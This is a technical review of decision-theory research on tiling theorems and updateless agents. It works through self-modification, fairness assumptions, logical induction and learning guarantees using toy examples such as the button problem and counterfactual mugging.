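For the button agent, the chain fails at the Action Coordination assumption. The best pair is green and green, which the agent can work out from the payout rules, so it knows that J is green. It also knows that it follows UDT 1.0, but it is 80% sure that UDT 1.0 will pick red at the other press. It therefore gives "K = J" a probability of 0.2, but the assumption requires 1. The agent rightly wants to modify itself, because it values the rewiring at $10 and its best ordinary press at $4. Even "press red and force red later" would be worth $5 to it, because forcing the later press removes the risk of a mismatch.

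When the assumptions hold, the result is consistent with the Vingean principle, because the agent needs to know the rule that will produce its response to ō but not the response itself. The proof uses this rule, unlike the proof of Theorem 2.

An appendix to *Understanding Trust* contains an earlier version of Theorem 3, called Theorem 4, which makes the stricter assumption that learning one response never changes which other response is best. An agent that knows it always presses green satisfies Action Coordination but not this stricter condition, because it would switch to red if it learned that the other press was red. Theorem 4 therefore covers only problems where there is nothing to coordinate, whereas Theorem 3 also covers agents that already coordinate well. But Theorem 4 has a stronger conclusion, that no modification is better than its own harmless counterpart. This conclusion fails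 for the green-pressing agent, because "press red and force red" is worth $5 to it and simply pressing red is worth nothing, though pressing green is better than both.

The proof of Theorem 3 refers to two of the theorem's assumptions by names that appear nowhere else in the paper, probably left over from a draft. This doesn't affect the argument, but it fits the paper's description of the work as preliminary.

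### What does fairness exclude?

Any tiling theorem needs a fairness assumption. If a customer paid $100 to every program that overwrote its own code, a sensible program would do so. Demski and colleagues follow Yudkowsky in calling a problem fair if success depends on the agent's choices and not on the details of how it thinks. Punishing an agent for walking east is fair, because it could walk in another direction, but punishing it for being written in C++ instead of Python is unfair.

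In *coherent care*, Demski builds part of this into his definition of a decision problem. A problem may run the agent's decision procedure on any situation and depend on its outputs, but it may not depend on the procedure's source code. This still allows problems involving Omega, which needs to know only what the agent would do.

Fairness in this sense excludes some ordinary reasons for upgrading software. Under Policy Fairness, a planner that produces the same schedules with fewer resources is worth no more than the old one, as in Diffractor's second theorem. Another excluded reason can arise when business partners inspect code. A partner may trust a promise only if it is hard-wired, because a fixed rule is easier to verify than a complicated program that would choose to keep the promise. The warehouse program would then gain by hard-wiring the promise, even if it would have kept it anyway.

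Fine-Grained Fairness is an assumption about the agent's beliefs, so it can also fail when the environment responds only to behaviour. Suppose two firms run identical planning programs, and next month each program will decide whether to lend the other firm a van. Lending lowers a firm's payoff by 1, and borrowing raises it by 3. Each program expects its copy to decide as it does, so lending is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and refusing is worth 0. Today, only one of the programs has a chance to rewire itself to refuse. Rewiring is weaker evidence about what the copy will do than refusing next month would be. If the program still thinks the copy will lend with probability 0.9, rewiring is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so it prefers to modify itself. Fine-Grained Fairness would require a refusal caused by rewiring to be worth 0, the same as a refusal chosen next month.

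One could reply that this is another kind of unfairness, because the rewiring and the later decision are different ways of arriving at the same behaviour. That preserves the theorem but makes the fairness assumption a strong one. A programmer who decides today what an AI will do in a thousand years probably decides much as other programmers would. If the AI made the same decision itself, it might have more in common with other advanced AIs. The two decisions would then be evidence about different things, and an updateless agent cares about that evidence.

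An agent can also behave oddly on a fair problem. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance of living in "Lizard World", where lizards reward anyone whose policy matches what an updating agent would do. Suppose the reward is $1,000. Refusing to pay Omega is then worth $500 on average, while paying is worth half of $45, or $22.50. The agent therefore refuses to pay even when it can plainly see that it is on Earth. The lizards' reward depends only on what a policy does, so Policy Fairness holds, and a UDT 1.1 agent with this prior has no reason to modify itself.

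For this reason, *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* treats a powerful UDT agent as dangerous unless its prior is close enough to human beliefs. An agent that updates can eventually stop caring about Lizard World, but a UDT agent's prior "never washes out", and the people around it suffer the consequences. Tiling makes this worse, because an agent that sees no reason to modify itself will also keep its bad prior.

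### Why only one response may change

The theorem fails without Limited Self-Modification. In a version of the button problem with a third press, the agent gets $10 for three greens, $5 for three reds and nothing otherwise. If the agent is certain that it presses red every time, it gives a green press a probability of zero, so it has to evaluate that press by putting it into the payout rules.

With any one press fixed at red, the best pair of responses at the other two is red and red, worth $5, and red is also the best response at each press separately. Action Coordination therefore holds for every pair, and so do the other assumptions. As the theorem implies, rewiring a single response is never worth more than $5. But an action that presses green and forces green at both other presses is worth $10. The assumptions compare responses two at a time, so they don't rule out cases where the agent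 can do better only by changing three.

One could assume coordination among larger groups of responses, but for a modification that changes every response, this comes close to assuming Policy Coordination again. Demski and colleagues suspect that the restriction could be much weaker, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn from experience. An agent can never finish observing the consequences of a modification that changes infinitely many responses, either directly or through an endless chain of further modifications, so it cannot learn whether the modification was a good idea.

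The restriction to known responses matters more for the warehouse program. In this model, a modification is a list of what the agent will do, and the theorem shows that the agent does not prefer such a list to its own future judgment. But the new planner is attractive because it can solve problems that the old one can't, and the program has no list of the new planner's answers. As in Diffractor's first theorem, the agent can compare itself only with alternatives whose behaviour it can specify in advance.

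### Knowing how good a move will be before finding it

Demski and colleagues call Faith in Joint Argmax "rather strong" and count it among the weaknesses of their proof. When the agent supposes that its later response comes from the best pair, it must expect at least the exact value of that pair. This requires more than knowing the obvious fact that the best choice achieves the best value. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call it "almost a violation" of the Vingean principle, because the agent doesn't need to know its later action but must estimate that action's value as well as if it did.

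For example, suppose today's action is settled, and tomorrow the warehouse program will choose between two routes. It expects a utility of 0.6 if it supposes that it takes the coast road and 0.5 if it supposes that it takes the hill road, so the best value is 0.6. But the program is uncertain about its own estimates, and assigns a 30% chance that they favour the hill road. If it treats which road they favour as no evidence about the roads themselves, it values "whichever road comes out best" at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57. This is 0.03 below the best value, so the assumption fails.

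The program could meet the assumption by working out for certain that the coast road comes out best, or by trusting its comparison enough to expect 0.6 whichever road it favours. A bounded agent often cannot do the first, and the second is very close to the trust that the theorem is supposed to explain. But *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that missing the assumption by 0.03 here weakens the conclusion by at most 0.03.

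Working out for certain which response is best would cause another problem. Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure both require certainty, and together they imply that the agent is certain to give response J. If it also knows which response J is, it is certain what it will do and assigns every other response probability zero. UDT 1.0 evaluates each option by conditioning on it, so it can't compare its options in this case. The theorem therefore applies most naturally to an agent that doesn't know which response is best, but Faith in Joint Argmax is hardest to justify for such an agent.

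The proof also nests expected values, as when the agent estimates the result of choosing whatever its own estimates favour. This requires a probability distribution that can describe itself. Demski and colleagues suggest using the 2013 framework of Christiano and colleagues, but note that no computer could run it, so the improved theorem would still be somewhat unrealistic.

### Actions that might disturb the agent

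Many real actions may or may not modify an agent. Moving a server may damage its disk, and an attempt to repair a circuit may fail. The model in *Understanding Trust* cannot represent either case, because it classifies each action in advance as a modification or not, and treats every modification as certain to have its known effect.

Demski's follow-up paper for the 2025 ILIAD conference, *Communication & Trust*, drops this division. Instead, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This weakens the earlier paper's assumptions about which actions modify the agent, what they change and how reliably they work. Demski considers it an incremental improvement.

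With this change, an agent's trust in itself affects ordinary decisions. Suppose the warehouse program could save $50 by moving to a cheaper server room, but the move has a 1% chance of corrupting its planning code and causing late orders costing $8,000. The expected damage is $80, so the program stays. This is because it expects to make much better decisions with its code intact than with it corrupted. A program that expected corruption to improve its decisions would have a reason to move even without the $50.

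A theorem for this setting has to allow for accidents as well as deliberate changes. It also can't require the agent to refuse every action that might affect its own computation, because then the agent could do nothing. For example, the program should still move if moving saves $100.

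## What can an updateless agent rely on before it has had time to think?

An updateless agent judges every action by the beliefs it started with. That works if those beliefs are reasonable, but the early prices of a logical inductor, which serve as its beliefs, can be almost anything. If the warehouse program has to act as its first-day self would have wanted, it may have to rely on a belief that 17 is probably even. Demski and colleagues call such a prior "terrible" and think that judgments based on it would be basically arbitrary.

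The program could rely on a somewhat later day's prices instead, as policy selection does, but no known principle picks the day.

### Handing control to a stronger self

In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Garrabrant (2017) explains why limited computing power makes such a difference. In the toy models where UDT is well defined, the agent is logically omniscient and learns only by observing the world. It is therefore as capable at the start as it will ever be. It can choose a complete policy immediately, and its later selves only have to look up what to do.

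A bounded agent's later selves also know more mathematics. The early agent can't list everything they might work out, so it has to choose a complicated program for them to run without understanding what that program will do. Garrabrant compares this to a person who builds a more powerful AI and wants it to keep doing her bidding. She is in control at first, because she designs the AI, but may find it hard to stay in control.

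The early self therefore has to trust later selves whose thinking it can't do itself, which brings back the Vingean problem.

Another idea was to use a *universal inductor* as a better starting point. This is roughly a logical inductor that never receives any theorems, so it keeps mathematical questions open. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* traces its failure to confusing two kinds of uncertainty. A universal inductor represents uncertainty about which axioms hold, but the agent needs uncertainty about what a particular computation will output. Uncertainty about axioms doesn't produce uncertainty about a digit of pi, because consistent theories that extend ordinary arithmetic all give the same digit, even though they disagree about many other things. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers how universal inductors handle counterfactual mugging when Omega uses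 such a digit instead of a coin, and questions whether an agent can be fully updateless.

### When should the agent use what it has learned?

Even an ordinary UDT agent doesn't always ignore new information. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some demonstration flips before the flip that counts. As before, Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands heads, and if it lands tails, Omega may pay $100 depending on what the agent would have done after heads.

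In version A, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing the same demonstration flips. Suppose those flips give heads a probability of p. A policy of paying after them is then worth, on average:

100(1 − p) − 10p = 100 − 110p.

This is positive if p is below 10/11, so the agent should pay when p is below 10/11 and refuse when it is above. If all biases start out equally likely, the probability that the next flip lands heads after n heads in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight heads, p is 9/10 and paying gains $1 on average. After nine, p is 10/11 and paying and refusing are equally good. After ten, paying loses about 83 cents on average.

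In version B, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the demonstration flips it might have seen. Let r be the probability of seeing ten heads. A policy of paying after ten heads raises Omega's chance of paying out by r. Averaged over all biases, the final flip lands tails half the time, so this is worth r × 0.5 × $100 = $50r. The policy costs r × 11/12 × $10, or about $9r. For any other sequence of flips, with r now its probability, the gain is still $50r and the cost is at most $10r. The agent should therefore always pay, and its policy is worth $45, as in the original problem.

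Omega takes the demonstration flips into account in version A and ignores them in version B. In each version, the agent's best policy is to do the same.

The general rule comes from splitting an expected value into branches, one for each observation o that the agent might make. Let φ be the supposition that the agent responds to one particular observation, o₁, with a certain action. Then:

E(u | φ) = Σₒ p(o | φ) · E(u | φ, o).

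Suppose the choice of action changes the expected utility in branch o₁ but not in any other branch, and doesn't change the probability of any branch. The terms for the other branches are then the same for every action, so the agent ranks its actions by E(u | φ, o₁), as an agent that had updated on o₁ would. For example, if the warehouse program's response to snow has no effect on sunny days, the program can choose its snow routes without considering sunny days.

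Counterfactual mugging violates the condition on utility, because paying after heads raises the value of the tails branch. An example in Diffractor's *UDT1.01*, a series of posts from 2024, violates the condition on probability, because how the owner of a house would respond to a letter affects how likely the letter is to arrive. The house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000. A reliable predictor sends the letter if either the house has termites or the owner will respond by sending $100, but not both. The chance of termites is the same either way. An owner who would pay gets the letter in the 99% of cases without termites, and loses $199 on average. One who wouldn't pay gets it only in the 1% of cases with termites, and loses $100 on average.

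Demski and colleagues sum up the rule as "UDT behaves updatefully unless it thinks it has a good reason not to". They would like a bounded agent to apply the same rule to the results of its own computations, so that a bad prior does less damage. But the agent also uses its prior to judge what counts as a good reason. If its early beliefs contain imaginary connections between branches, like the lizards who reward updating, it will think it has a good reason when it doesn't.

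### Belief states as observations

To apply the rule to thinking, we need to know what a bounded agent observes when it thinks. An ordinary observation is something like a forecast or a coin flip, but a program that computes for another hour may change many of its probabilities without receiving any new input. We can't describe this change as a list of newly proven facts, because the program also makes uncertain inferences from the facts it has.

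Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's whole belief state as the observation. For a logical inductor, the belief state is the complete list of the day's prices, so a policy is a function from price lists to actions.

UDT then has to weigh the possible price lists by their probability, and a logical inductor can't do this directly. On any day it prices only finitely many sentences. A sentence that states the complete price list has to mention every sentence on that list, so it is far longer than any of them and has no price that day. If the inductor prices 1,000 sentences today, the sentence "today's prices are 0.6 for the first, 0.25 for the second, …" has to mention all 1,000.

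### Turning price changes into Bayesian updates

Sam Eisenstat proposed a way around this in unpublished work, which Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix. His method, *Bayesian logical induction*, starts with a logical inductor whose daily price lists Q₁, Q₂, … obey the basic laws of probability. For example, the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. The method then uses these prices to build a second market with prices P₁, P₂, ….

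On day n, a sentence is *small* if the original market prices it and *large* otherwise. The number of small sentences must grow faster than any polynomial in n, so that we can set the prices of large sentences however we like without letting any efficient trader exploit the market. Sentences that state a whole price list are large, so Eisenstat can choose their prices freely.

He also rounds the prices, so that only finitely many lists are possible on each day. The rounding must become finer quickly enough for the result to remain a logical inductor. "Qₙ = L" denotes the sentence that the list on day n is L, and L[φ] denotes the price of φ in L. The new market must meet four constraints.

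1. For a sentence φ that is small on day n, Pₙ(φ) is the original price Qₙ(φ), rounded.
2. If the market supposes that a later list is L, it adopts L's prices: Pₙ(φ | Qₘ = L) = L[φ] for any day m after n.
3. If it supposes that it knows the lists for several later days, it adopts the prices of the latest.
4. Today's price is the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by the probability of each list:

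Pₙ₋₁(φ) = Σ_L Pₙ₋₁(Qₙ = L) · L[φ].

Suppose φ has a price of 0.6 today, and tomorrow's list will be either A, where its price is 0.9, or B, where its price is 0.3. By the fourth constraint, A and B must each have a probability of 0.5. The same probabilities apply to every other sentence, so if ψ has a price of 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B, its price today has to be 0.5.

Now suppose that tomorrow's list turns out to be A. By the first constraint, the new price of φ is 0.9. By the second, 0.9 is also the probability that today's market gives φ on the supposition that tomorrow's list is A. So the market has moved to exactly the probability it would reach by Bayesian updating, with the new price list as its evidence:

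Pₙ₊₁(φ) = Pₙ(φ | Qₙ₊₁ = L), where L is the actual list for day n + 1.

The new market is still a logical inductor, because it agrees with the original on small sentences, apart from rounding. The deductive process must also eventually confirm which list was the real one. This construction gives UDT a set of possible observations with a probability for each. Today's price also exactly equals the expected price tomorrow, whereas an ordinary logical inductor guarantees this only in the limit.

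The second constraint is van Fraassen's reflection principle, which gives the wrong answer for the self-referring sentences that made a softened threshold necessary. If φ is "the rounded price of φ on day m will be below 0.5", a list that prices φ at 0.5 makes φ false, but the constraint still requires a probability of 0.5. No trader can profit from this error, because the supposition is a large sentence.

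### A market that expects never to learn

The four constraints also allow a solution that makes the construction useless. The market can give probability 1 to tomorrow's prices being the same as today's, and 0 to every other list of prices. The fourth constraint then only requires today's price to equal itself.

Prices do change, and each change is then an update on something to which the market had assigned probability zero. This would be disastrous for a UDT agent, because it weighs each branch by its probability and so would be indifferent to what it does in every branch where further thinking changes its mind.

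The market's probabilities for short sentences would probably conflict with its probabilities for long ones. "Some price will change tomorrow" is a short sentence, and a logical inductor learns that its prices keep changing, although it can be certain of the opposite on finitely many days. So the market could be nearly sure that some price will change while giving zero probability to each particular list of prices in which one does. In ordinary logical induction this wouldn't matter, since the probabilities of long sentences don't have to be consistent with each other. But Eisenstat's construction was meant to give long sentences sensible probabilities, and Demski and colleagues conclude that it is incomplete.

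They also propose a version without rounding, which replaces the sum in the fourth constraint with an integral. For each possible list, it uses the probability that tomorrow's real list lies within a distance ε of that list, and then lets ε shrink to zero. The formula can't be right as printed, because the integral shrinks to zero along with ε, which would give every sentence a price of zero. It at least needs to be rescaled to keep the total probability at 1.

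### Conditions that might be enough

To choose an action, UDT needs probabilities for belief states and also an estimate of the agent's utility on the supposition "my response to price list L is a". That supposition contains L, so it is large too, and Eisenstat's constraints don't determine what follows from it. What the agent has learned about the effects of its actions is in its small beliefs, and it has to carry that knowledge over to the large ones.

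Demski and colleagues suggest two further conditions. *Real-valued coherence* requires expected values to be consistent with each other. For example, the expected cost of fuel plus the expected cost of wages should equal the expected cost of both. *Universal instantiation*, which comes from Martín Soto, requires the agent to believe each particular case of a general claim at least as strongly as the claim itself, even when the sentence about that case is large. So if the warehouse program is 95% sure that taking the coast road adds an hour under any price list, it should be at least 95% sure that this is true under list L.

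Universal instantiation also seems to rule out the market that expects no change. Suppose the market is 95% sure of the short sentence "whatever today's list is, tomorrow's will be different". If it knows today's list is L, it must give "tomorrow's list is L" a probability of at most 5%.

The authors conjecture that some version of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 work under logical uncertainty and make "more realistic (if still woefully unrealistic)" tiling results possible. They don't show that a market can meet all the conditions at once. Demski and Soto had already tried adding rationality conditions to logical induction in 2023. They obtained a version of UDT, but according to the later paper it was not very good and the work produced no tiling theorem. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski still hoped to build on this work and considered it the area where new tiling theorems would be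 easiest to find.

### Updating on computations only

Soto came away from the project more doubtful, and argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that a fully satisfactory form of updatelessness probably doesn't exist and wouldn't greatly improve bargaining between powerful agents anyway.

In the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it learns like any other agent and then reacts as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self still has to decide which later information the agent's actions should depend on. If they depend on more of it, the agent can respond better to what it finds, but others may be able to exploit it. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who swerves whenever she learns that the other driver is committed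 to going straight gives him a reason to make that commitment. If both drivers commit early to avoid this, they crash. No rule independent of the agent's beliefs settles how much information its actions should depend on, and the agent has to decide before it has thought much about anything.

Soto doubts that very intelligent agents would find a way to coordinate, because the difficulty grows with their intelligence. A program that gets better at Go becomes more likely to beat a human, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. He allows that the ability to cooperate might grow faster than the ability to cheat, but says that this needs its own argument.

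Another commenter proposed a compromise in which the agent updates on the results of its computations but not on its observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it would still pay in the ordinary counterfactual mugging. It would refuse to pay if Omega used a digit of pi that the agent had already computed, but the commenter thought such cases would be rare.

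Soto answered, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, that there is no sharp line between what an agent computes and what it observes. The commenter thought it was easy to draw one for an agent with a given prior and a defined input channel. Soto worried more that other agents might not accept the same limit, and that bargaining could produce situations much like a mugging with a digit of pi.

The compromise is attractive because it doesn't need a sensible prior about mathematics, but an agent that adopts it doesn't tile. Before computing the digit, the agent would want to bind itself to pay. The commenter accepts that it might do this by building another agent, which is the kind of change a tiling theorem is supposed to make unnecessary. Soto adds that such an agent would have to commit itself early, based on the same poor beliefs.

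### Keeping an open mind about the prior

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024) takes a different view of what is wrong with the prior. Suppose Omega returns every week to ask for $100, always referring to the same coin flip. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have given up the $100. The calculation is the same each week, so a UDT agent pays forever. Demski expects many readers to start feeling foolish by the hundredth week, and to feel worse if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, since the other outcome was never possible.

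Demski considers a condition called *Eventual Learning*. At time t, the agent follows UDT using the beliefs it would have after updating on everything it had observed by an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. Such an agent eventually updates on every fact, including this coin flip, and stops paying. If f grows slowly, the agent should still be able to learn to pay when Omega uses a new coin each time. Demski doesn't claim that rational agents must satisfy the condition. The condition resembles policy selection and leaves open how fast f should grow.

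The alternative is to keep UDT as it is and restrict the prior so that no branch's influence on another can last forever. Demski leaves open whether a prior can do this and still be broad enough to learn from. He compares the restriction to the assumption in learning theory that the environment contains no traps.

The post's imaginary critic first objects that any agent that updates has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. Demski replies that he knows of no tiling theorem for UDT, and that an agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance. Theorem 1 of *Understanding Trust* has since weakened this reply, but the theorem is about an agent that can evaluate every policy, so the reply may still be right about bounded agents.

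The critic then argues that an agent must trust its own prior, because by its own calculations no other beliefs would serve it better. Demski answers that this is true only of beliefs the agent can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs, or her own later ones, are more accurate than her present ones without knowing what those more accurate beliefs are. The critic suggests treating them as one more observation, but they may be too large to fit inside her present beliefs, as with the price lists.

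Demski's main argument concerns an AI that is supposed to use human beliefs as its prior. Suppose people have narrowed down what those beliefs are to two candidates but can't tell which is right, while the AI will be able to. If acting on the wrong one would be a catastrophe, they will want the AI to find out which is right and discard the other, instead of compromising between them forever. People are just as unsure about which prior they themselves endorse, so Demski thinks they too should revise it as they learn more. A commenter who had helped to formulate *open-minded updatelessness* says an agent may have grounds to revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it hadn't considered, or when it reflects on how anyone should choose a prior.

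Soto replied that the trade-off remains, and that this only explores which partial commitments look safest from our current perspective. A defender answered that if the agent knows a specific reason why revising its prior would be harmful, open-minded updatelessness can itself recommend that it stop revising. If the agent knows of no such reason, the defender argued, assuming that revision does harm would be arbitrary.

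Demski also sketches a way to limit how much an agent gives up for worlds that turn out not to exist. The agent's hypotheses could bargain with each other instead of each getting a fixed weight. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times. One standard bargaining solution maximises the product of what the two sides end up with.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth in the world that benefits | Wealth in the world that pays | Product |
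|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The bargaining agent pays twice, while one that maximises average wealth pays all five times. Demski admits that the agent gets nothing in return in the world where it pays, so it has no reason there to agree unless the mugging is part of a larger bargain. He does not work out the theory.

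### Fewer possible environments

Diffractor set out to help Demski and Soto turn UDT into an algorithm, and concluded that the usual version requires too much of the prior. UDT 1.1 makes an agent that is "kinda dumb" at the start compare far too many policies, and it also needs an enormous amount of data.

In the general form of the problem, what happens next can depend on the agent's whole policy, so a full description of one environment has to state what would happen in every situation under every policy. Diffractor objects that UDT theorists assume all this data from the start and never explain how an agent could get it. Without restrictions on the environment, the agent needs all of it, because for any policy there is a possible environment that rewards exactly that policy and punishes any departure from it.

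Learning theorists face the same obstacle with arbitrary functions, and respond by considering a smaller class. Diffractor proposes doing this for UDT, with environments simple enough for an agent to discover who can predict it and which commitments benefit it. One might object that an agent that discovers such things is updating. Diffractor replies that people can raise this objection only because they leave the prior so vague. Diffractor expects any prior found to have good properties to put most of its weight on a restricted, learnable class of environments.

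The proposed algorithm resembles UDT 1.0. It improves its policy step by step until no small change helps, but does not coordinate responses across branches. That may be good enough for many practical purposes, but it could leave an agent pressing red twice in the button problem. Even if the algorithm works, a tiling theorem for it would need something like the coordination assumptions in *Understanding Trust*. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the series index lists only the first five.

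## Can learning replace the assumption of logical omniscience?

Theorem 3 of *Understanding Trust* assumes that an updateless agent is certain of facts about its own choices that it may not have the computing power to work out. If the agent faces the same kind of decision repeatedly, it could perhaps learn these facts from experience. In *coherent care*, Demski argues that decision theorists should not drop the requirement that an agent's probabilities match what happens unless they replace it with guarantees about what the agent can learn. Oesterheld and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind. *Tiling Without Omniscience* is an unreviewed attempt to use them to weaken the assumptions of Theorem 3.

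### Promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that each day picks one option from a finite list, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option each day and promises a reward for it. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis on any day when the promised reward is higher than the agent's own estimate.

A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if it rejects a hypothesis on infinitely many days, it must have evidence from tests, which are days when it took the recommended option. The evidence is the hypothesis's record:

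sum over all tests so far of (reward received − reward promised).

On the days when the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall without limit.

Suppose the agent can take a certain 0.4 each day or bet on a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits better than chance, the bet pays 0.5 on average over any infinite series of tests. The hypothesis's record then rises by about 0.01 per test, so the agent may reject it on only finitely many days. After that, the agent's own estimate is always at least 0.49. Since the agent must not overestimate, it has to earn at least 0.49 on average, so it must bet on at least 90% of days. Hypotheses that promise 0.499 and 0.4999 raise this to 99% and 99.9%. The agent therefore learns to treat the digits like coin flips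 (Theorem 4), although it may bet foolishly at first.

Promises also protect the agent from misleading tests. If the warehouse program compared two planners by their average rewards, it could reject the better planner because it had tried that one mostly on snowy mornings. A hypothesis can allow for the snow by promising less on those mornings.

### The option the agent doesn't take

An agent that uses a logical inductor can take the $5 forever, because its market never settles bets on the $10, but a boundedly rational inductive agent can't. Suppose the reward is 0.5 for taking the $5 and 1 for taking the $10. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" promises more than any estimate below 1, so the agent must either raise its estimate or keep testing the hypothesis. Each test yields exactly the promised reward, so the hypothesis's record, meaning the total reward received in tests minus the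 total promised, stays at zero. The agent can then reject the hypothesis on only finitely many days, and it has to take the $10 on nearly all days to avoid overestimating its reward.

The agent learns an option's reward by taking it, and the theory assigns no reward to options the agent doesn't take. This matters in the *Simplified Adversarial Offer*, where option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option its program chooses and would prefer the other one, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent gets nothing whenever it takes B, while the prediction that taking A gives 0.5 is always correct, so the agent learns to take A on nearly all days. B would have given 1 on those days, but the agent never has to estimate this.

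Learning theorists would usually count the missing 0.5 as regret. Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can mean earning less. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 but has regret, because the second option would have paid 1. An agent that always takes the second option has no regret, because the first would have paid the same, but it earns only 0.25.

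### An auction among hypotheses

The paper gives an algorithm for such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account that starts empty. Every day, each hypothesis receives a small allowance and bids what it promises, or its balance if that is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the agent's reward, so a hypothesis that keeps promising too much runs out of money.

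The allowances must be small on average because they limit how much the agent can overestimate. But each hypothesis's total allowance must grow without limit, so that it always eventually has enough for another test. In the paper's example, the i-th hypothesis receives 1/(n·i²) on day n. This limits the agent's average overestimate to about 0.012 after 1,000 days.

The same allowance can make the agent very slow to learn. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends the $5, the fifth recommends the $10, and no others compete. The fifth wins only once its account exceeds 0.5, which takes about 150,000 days. With an allowance of 1/(√n·i²), this would take 49 days, but the bound on the average overestimate after 1,000 days would be about 0.10.

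The agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would never take that option, so it would never test the hypothesis (Theorem 2). A similar restriction applied to the maximiser in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, which had to be able to run every rival.

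The requirement to test hypotheses is a serious problem for an agent that can modify itself. If a hypothesis recommends installing the new planner and promises a reward of 1, the warehouse program can test this only by installing the planner, which may be irreversible. The theory is also *myopic*, meaning that the agent learns to maximise the current day's reward and ignores how its choice affects later days, but those later effects are the reason to choose one successor over another.

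### Learning the best pair of responses

*Tiling Without Omniscience* applies this theory to Theorem 3. The write-up has no date or named author, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025. It appears on the website of Ed, a researcher in alignment and quantitative finance who is doing a PhD in mathematics. Nobody seems to have published a review or reply.

The write-up starts with Faith in Joint Argmax, the assumption that requires an agent to know how good its best pair of responses is without knowing which pair it is. Suppose the agent underestimates this value by ε. The proof of Theorem 3 uses the assumption only once, and every other step is an exact equality or an inequality in the direction the proof needs. The error therefore does not grow, and the agent values a self-modifying action at most ε above its best ordinary action.

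The next step is to show that ε shrinks as the agent learns. Suppose each pair of responses has a fixed true value. Every day, the agent picks the pair with the highest estimate, and its regret is the best pair's value minus the value of the pair it picked. In the button problem, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, green and green is worth 1, red and red is worth 0.5, and a mixed pair is worth 0. Each test of the hypothesis "green and green, for 0.99" yields at least 0.01 more than the promised reward, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.99 and earn at least that much on average. The same holds for promised rewards closer to 1, so average regret tends to zero (Theorem 2 of the write-up).

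But this agent learns about pairs, so it chooses both responses together. UDT 1.0 has trouble with the button problem because it chooses them separately, and learning alone would not solve that. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two of their agents play a game against each other, they can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. Neither press can guarantee more than zero, so two such agents, each controlling one button, could press red almost every time.

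It is also unclear whether the write-up measures the right error. It measures regret, which depends on the true value of the pair the agent picked. Faith in Joint Argmax is about what the agent expects if it supposes that its other response comes from the best pair. An agent could pick the best pair every day and still expect too little under that supposition.

### Errors in the other steps

Theorem 3 also requires the agent to be certain that it follows UDT 1.0 and that choosing a response separately gives the same result as choosing it as part of the best pair. *Tiling Without Omniscience* instead allows a small probability that the agent is wrong about each.

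Suppose the proof replaces one assumption about the agent's other response with another, and the two agree unless an unlikely event occurs. If this event has a probability of 2% under the first assumption and 3% under the second, the replacement changes expected utility by at most 0.05, because utility lies between 0 and 1. If the certainty about UDT 1.0 adds an error of 0.02 and Faith in Joint Argmax adds 0.03, the agent values modifying itself at most 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.10 more than its best ordinary action.

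This part of the argument is sound, and it is useful because it shows that Theorem 3 doesn't fail completely when its assumptions are slightly false. But it doesn't show that the errors become small, which would require several more premises.

### The final theorem

Theorem 5 in *Tiling Without Omniscience* combines these results, with five premises about the problem and one condition on the agent's beliefs. "True value" means the value that the agent's estimates should reach in the limit.

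1. *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modifying action changes one response and cannot force further modifications.
2. *Fine-Grained Fairness*: forcing a response is worth the same as giving it freely.
3. *Action-Coordination Honesty*: of all the actions available at an observation, including self-modifying ones, the one with the highest true value leaves the agent unchanged.
4. *Independence between branches*: learning how the agent responds to one observation does not change the probabilities of its responses to the other.
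5. *A dominant action*: one of the actions that leave the agent unchanged is at least as good as all the others, whatever the agent does at the other observation. It is also strictly better than each of them for at least one response that has a positive probability.
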